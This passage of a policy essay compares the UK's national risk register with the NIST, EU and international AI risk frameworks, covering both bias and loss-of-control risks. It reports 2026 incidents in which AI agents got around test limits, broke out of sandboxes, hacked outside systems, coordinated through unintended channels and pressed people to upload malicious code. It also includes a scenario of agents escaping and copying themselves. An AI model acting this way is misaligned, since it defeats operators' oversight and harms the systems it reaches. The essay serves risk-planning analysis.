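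Arrangements for sudden catastrophes may also miss harm that builds up slowly. UKHSA's assessment omits chronic diseases such as diabetes, although people with diabetes were more likely to die from Covid-19. It does include some emergencies with gradual causes, such as a measles outbreak after years of falling vaccination rates. A specialist register can therefore account for chronic problems, but only those that lead to an anticipated event.

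Some AI harms may never produce such an event. At a RAND discussion in 2024, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux said he worried about "incremental harms that worsen over time" and compared AI to climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". If people gradually handed important decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, there might be no single day when the situation crossed a threshold for emergency action. Officials would have to choose warning signs in advance, such as how often staff overrule a system's recommendations, and decide what to do if the figures worsened.

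## How AI risk frameworks list bias beside catastrophic harms

Britain's national risk system has a single chapter on AI that covers both biased decisions and biological weapons. Frameworks for AI developers also list these kinds of harm together, usually with more detail on testing than a national register. They lack a common scale, so a company that follows them closely still has no agreed way to compare bias with an attack. Officials could write a register entry for loss of control today, but its likelihood score would be close to a guess.

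### AI in the UK's national system

The UK has classed AI as a chronic risk since its 2023 register, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*. The UK government's 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a four-page chapter on AI, mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The chapter warns that biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, especially for vulnerable groups. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material, and people with little skill can use it to carry out cyber attacks. Automation may put people out of work and reduce income tax revenue. One line in a diagram of connected risks says that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons", which links the chapter to the register's entries on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

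The chapter does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures and create "serious and novel security risks". It explains bias in several sentences and gives biological weapons one line, but officials do not necessarily think bias is the bigger danger, because they assess biological attacks separately as acute risks, with scenarios and scores. Neither the analysis nor the public register includes a scenario or score for loss of control.

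In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment but replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament). He also pointed to the technology department's AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society as well as loss of control. He did not say how likely or harmful officials thought that register's loss-of-control scenarios were. The national register published five months later had seven new risks (Defence Online, 2026), and loss of control was not among them.

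The government has disbanded the technology department, and Saran (2026) reported in July, in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, that peers were asking it about that decision. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now has posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and the culture department is helping to plan for AI incidents. One of these three departments presumably inherited the AI register, but an outsider cannot easily tell which one would be responsible for an overdue action on loss of control.

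The 2026 national register treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The UK government's guide explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. This approach works well when people use AI as a tool. In November 2026 attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested that they had used AI. The register's cyber entries can cover such an attack because the department has to restore the same services whether or not AI helped. The entries fit less well if an AI system acts against the wishes of everyone involved, because there may be no attacker to deter or arrest.

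### How three AI frameworks build their lists

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile*, a voluntary guide to AI systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks in alphabetical order without ranking them. Help with chemical and biological weapons comes first and harmful bias comes sixth. Other entries include false answers, loss of privacy and environmental damage.

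NIST then suggests about 200 actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses. A company worried about bias can use the labels to find tests that compare how a system treats different groups. NIST also asks organisations to record how likely and how large each harm could be, but lets them choose the scale. The profile leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems and has no entry for loss of control.

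In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader framework that the profile supplements. The instruction reflected the administration's priorities, not new evidence about how much harm those problems cause. A shared list can therefore lose an everyday harm for political reasons, even if no catastrophic risk competes with it.

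The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that could affect society on a large scale, and the code's examples include discrimination and threats to privacy. A developer may decide that bias in its model is not a risk on that scale. The AI Act deals with hiring software mainly through separate rules for high-risk uses.

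For each risk that qualifies, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It compares the results with tiers it defined in advance, usually by what a model can do, such as guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, hold back the model, or withdraw it. Developers must also report serious incidents. The deadlines range from two days, for major disruption to critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms.

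The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on advanced AI but does not recommend policies. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, beside unreliable answers, though the experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The 2025 edition had a section on bias, but the 2026 edition, which concentrates on newer risks from the most capable systems, does not.

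| Feature | National Risk Register | NIST profile | EU code | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit listed | A national emergency | A type of harm or a cause of harm | A large-scale risk from one company's model | A topic on which there is research |
| Time horizon | Two years for attacks, five for other risks | None fixed | The model's whole life | Present evidence and likely developments |
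| Scenario | A reasonable worst case for each risk | Examples only | Written by the developer | Examples only |
| Likelihood | Five bands | Left to each organisation | Estimated by the developer in any suitable form | Discussed without a score |
| Impact scale | 1 to 5, with common thresholds | Left to each organisation | No common scale | None |
| Owner | A lead government department | Roles chosen by each organisation | Staff named by the developer | None |
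| What triggers action | A score of 5 brings a central government plan | Limits set by each organisation | Risk tiers and reporting deadlines | Nothing |

Two companies that follow the EU code could both call a risk "moderate" and mean very different things. The UK register's thresholds for deaths and costs, although coarse, give departments a shared meaning for each score. A high score on the register does not restrict anyone, but a bad result under the code can stop a company from releasing a product.

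None of the three AI frameworks specifies how a company should divide its staff between bias and weapons misuse. Managers must decide that, and their decision matters much more than whether the two harms appear on one list. The EU code probably affects the decision, since a company must assess weapons misuse but may be able to explain why bias does not qualify.

### A loss-of-control entry and a bias entry

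Officials writing a loss-of-control scenario could start with several incidents from the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of a House of Commons committee, several OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July to get around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

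Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had also reported incidents. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended. Some agents tried to persuade people to take real-world actions, such as uploading malicious code.

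The two entries below are illustrations with invented figures. One extends the 2026 incidents into a national emergency, and the other describes biased hiring software.

| Field | Loss of control (acute) | Biased hiring software (chronic) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Agents escape from a test and copy themselves to servers in several countries. They break into company networks to gain computing power. Hospitals and payment systems fail for two weeks. | Of 100,000 qualified men and 100,000 equally qualified women who apply for jobs each year, the software shortlists 30,000 men and 21,000 women. |
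| Period | The next two years | Each year, with a ten-year outlook |
| Likelihood | 0.2–18%, with low confidence | Not used, because the harm is already happening |
| Size of harm | Impact score of 4, with a range from 3 to 5 | 9,000 women a year miss an interview, and the gap is growing |
| Owner | Cabinet Office | Business department |
| Trigger | An agent reaches any system outside its test environment | The shortlisting rate for one group falls below 80% of the rate for another |
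| First action | The developer cuts the agents off and alerts the government within an hour | The employer stops using the software and reviews past rejections |
| Test of progress | Timed shutdown exercises | The gap at the next yearly audit |
| Next review | After each major new model or serious incident | In one year |

The likelihood range comes from a simple model, which assumes that agents escape from developers' tests ten times a year and that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of those escapes leads to a national emergency. Over two years, the chance that at least one of the 20 escapes leads to an emergency would be about 0.2% (1 − 0.9999²⁰) at the low end and about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) at the high end. The low figure is at the edge of the UK's lowest likelihood band, and the high figure is in the second-highest band.

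If companies had to report escapes, officials could replace the invented figure of ten with an actual count. They would still have to judge what share of escapes leads to an emergency, but investigators could improve that judgement by asking which safeguards failed each time and which one finally worked. Refineries learn from small vapour releases in a similar way.

A likelihood score would be pointless for the hiring software, but its harm can be measured directly, unlike the harm in the acute entry. An auditor can count shortlisted applicants every year and see whether a correction has worked. The 80% threshold comes from American employment guidance. In the example, the rate is 21% for women and 30% for men, so the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold, and the employer would have to act. Regulators treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate, because a gap can have several causes.

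The two triggers differ because the harms unfold at different speeds. An employer that notices bias at a yearly audit has already harmed people, but it can still reconsider their applications. An agent that copies itself widely may be impossible to remove. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. The trigger for the acute entry therefore has to be a warning sign agreed on beforehand. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies define which events count as incidents, then follow a rapid response procedure when one happens. The proposal draws on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

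An escaped AI system does not fit neatly into either of the UK's categories, hazards and threats. Nobody intends the harm, so officials would probably call it a hazard and assess it over five years. But the system might search for weak defences and change its approach when blocked, as an attacker would. The illustrative entry uses the two-year period for threats because AI, like threats, changes quickly.

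The acute entry also covers only one degree of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cases by their severity and duration. In the illustration, engineers regain control after two weeks. If nobody could ever regain control, much of the entry would not apply, because a response plan assumes that the emergency will end. Officials might also exclude that case as too extreme for a reasonable worst-case scenario. A national register could therefore have a good entry for the milder event and still omit the outcome that worries many researchers most.

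Risks on the same subject can need different forms. If biased software stopped benefit payments to half a million people in one morning, the government would need an emergency plan. A gradual loss of control over AI would need the chronic form, with its yearly measurements.

### How AI differs from floods and pandemics

AI developers create the hazards they assess, whereas the Environment Agency does not cause the floods it assesses. Developers may also lose money if they judge a model too dangerous to release, and under the EU code they write the scenarios and set the limits themselves. National registers have a milder version of this problem, since departments score risks in their own sectors but do not usually profit from a low score.

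Narayan told Parliament in October that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, has been testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute's access to models depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to show the institute a model before release, or act if the institute's assessment is worse than their own.

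Independent testing also carries some risk. A tester with no product to sell has less reason to play down a danger, but it still has to run dangerous systems to learn what they can do. One of the summer's incidents happened during the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. The institute stopped the work, published an investigation and tightened its controls.

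There is much less historical data on AI systems escaping human control than on floods or even pandemics. No such escape has caused a national emergency, but this is only weakly reassuring because capable agents are so new. If such emergencies happened at an average rate of one a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

AI capabilities can also change greatly between assessments. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were improving even faster. At that rate, task length would grow from one hour to 28 hours over a two-year assessment period. It would grow nearly 800 times between the first *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025 and July 2029. The trend may well slow, but even one more year of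 it would make a detailed scenario seem dated. The NSRA's rolling updates would suit AI better than an analysis that officials revise once in a Parliament.

AI harms are more feasible to prevent than storms, because a company can decide not to train or release a model, while a government can only prepare for a hurricane. Narayan told developers in October that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He had also reported that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. An AI entry should therefore include more on prevention than the UK's pandemic plans did before 2020.

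The British government, though, may be unable to stop a dangerous foreign model from being developed, just as it cannot stop a storm. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of UK law. The committee of MPs found that the government lacked powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model, even within the UK. Some Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies. The UK can still strengthen its hospitals and payment systems against a dangerous model.

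### Where the comparison holds

National registers already include risks that have no direct precedent. The UK register, for example, lists a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a nuclear exchange between other countries. Officials also score attacks that have never happened, and they could assess AI in much the same way, by asking what a system can do, how often it disregards instructions in tests and how strong the controls around it are.

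The 2026 incidents strengthen the comparison because sceptics can no longer dismiss an escape from a test environment as speculation. The dispute is now about how far an escape could go. Peter Wallich, who used to manage AI risk at the AI Security Institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that tests had shown models bypassing safeguards "in ways institutions were not fully expecting".

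The incidents are still an uncertain guide to likelihood. Counting them could overstate the danger from ordinary use, because all of them happened in testing or development, sometimes after operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Some environments had faulty settings, and some agents had instructions they could not complete. In other cases, operators had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models continued to act as if this were true after they reached the real internet.

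It could also understate the danger. The organisations whose systems the agents reached had all met their own countries' cyber security standards, so ordinary defences were not enough. The UK has no general duty to report AI incidents, and companies may not have disclosed others. The government is considering how to identify and report near misses as part of its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Near-miss reports would give officials a much better basis for a likelihood score.

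### The dispute over adding AI emergencies

As soon as the 2023 register came out, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that studies extreme risks, objected that the register did not list AI among the acute risks. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) pointed out that the government itself recognised AI as both a chronic and an acute risk, and gave accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of sudden harm. CLTR also wanted the register to name who was responsible for each risk, with actions and deadlines, and wanted officials to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years. These proposals would help with bias as well as loss of control.

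In September 2025, CLTR published another report, on whether the UK was ready for AI security incidents. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the report warned that more powerful and widely used AI increases the risk of major incidents, including disruption to critical infrastructure. At RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argued for emergency response plans in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They also called for better protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because a government cannot contain a system if copies have already spread. The US security think tank CNAS (2025) recommended contingency plans for AI scenarios so that officials could act faster.

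These experts make a stronger case for having a plan than for having a score. The most direct objection to a score is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that forecasters have neither similar past events nor a tested theory from which to calculate the chance of human extinction from AI. Precise figures therefore make guesses seem more reliable than they are. The House of Lords Library has also described the likelihood and impact of loss of control as uncertain.

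The objection is persuasive for extinction and would also apply to a permanent loss of control. It is weaker for a two-week emergency caused by escaped agents, because officials can study near misses and test the safeguards that would have to fail. They could also publish the scenario with a wide likelihood range or no likelihood estimate. The public register already includes some attacks on the UK and its allies without scores, as CLTR noted in 2023.

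Another objection is that an AI entry would duplicate existing ones. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper records and extra staff, whether the cause is a faulty update or an escaped AI agent. A local planner would gain little from a separate entry, and officials might count the same disruption twice.

National planners would gain more. After a faulty update, engineers can restore their systems from backups. But escaped AI agents might break in again during the repairs, so the government would also need to find the agents' copies and ask foreign companies to shut down the servers running them. It would need to know whom to call at each developer and cloud company, and what to do if they refused. A plan for ordinary IT failures may not cover any of this, just as American plans for hurricane shelters did not cover testing for a virus.

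The government has started this work without adding a register entry. In March 2026 Narayan described its approach to emerging AI risks as long-term and science-led, in an answer on Parallel Parliament. By September he had announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a team to respond to incidents involving agents. In November the government promised another £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On the same day the AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

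Events seem to have influenced these decisions more than AI's place on a list. In August 2023, according to Tech Monitor, the opposition MP Darren Jones responded to the new register by asking the prime minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council. AI had been an official chronic risk for more than three years when Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on it, after the summer's escapes and within days of the attack on the benefits department.
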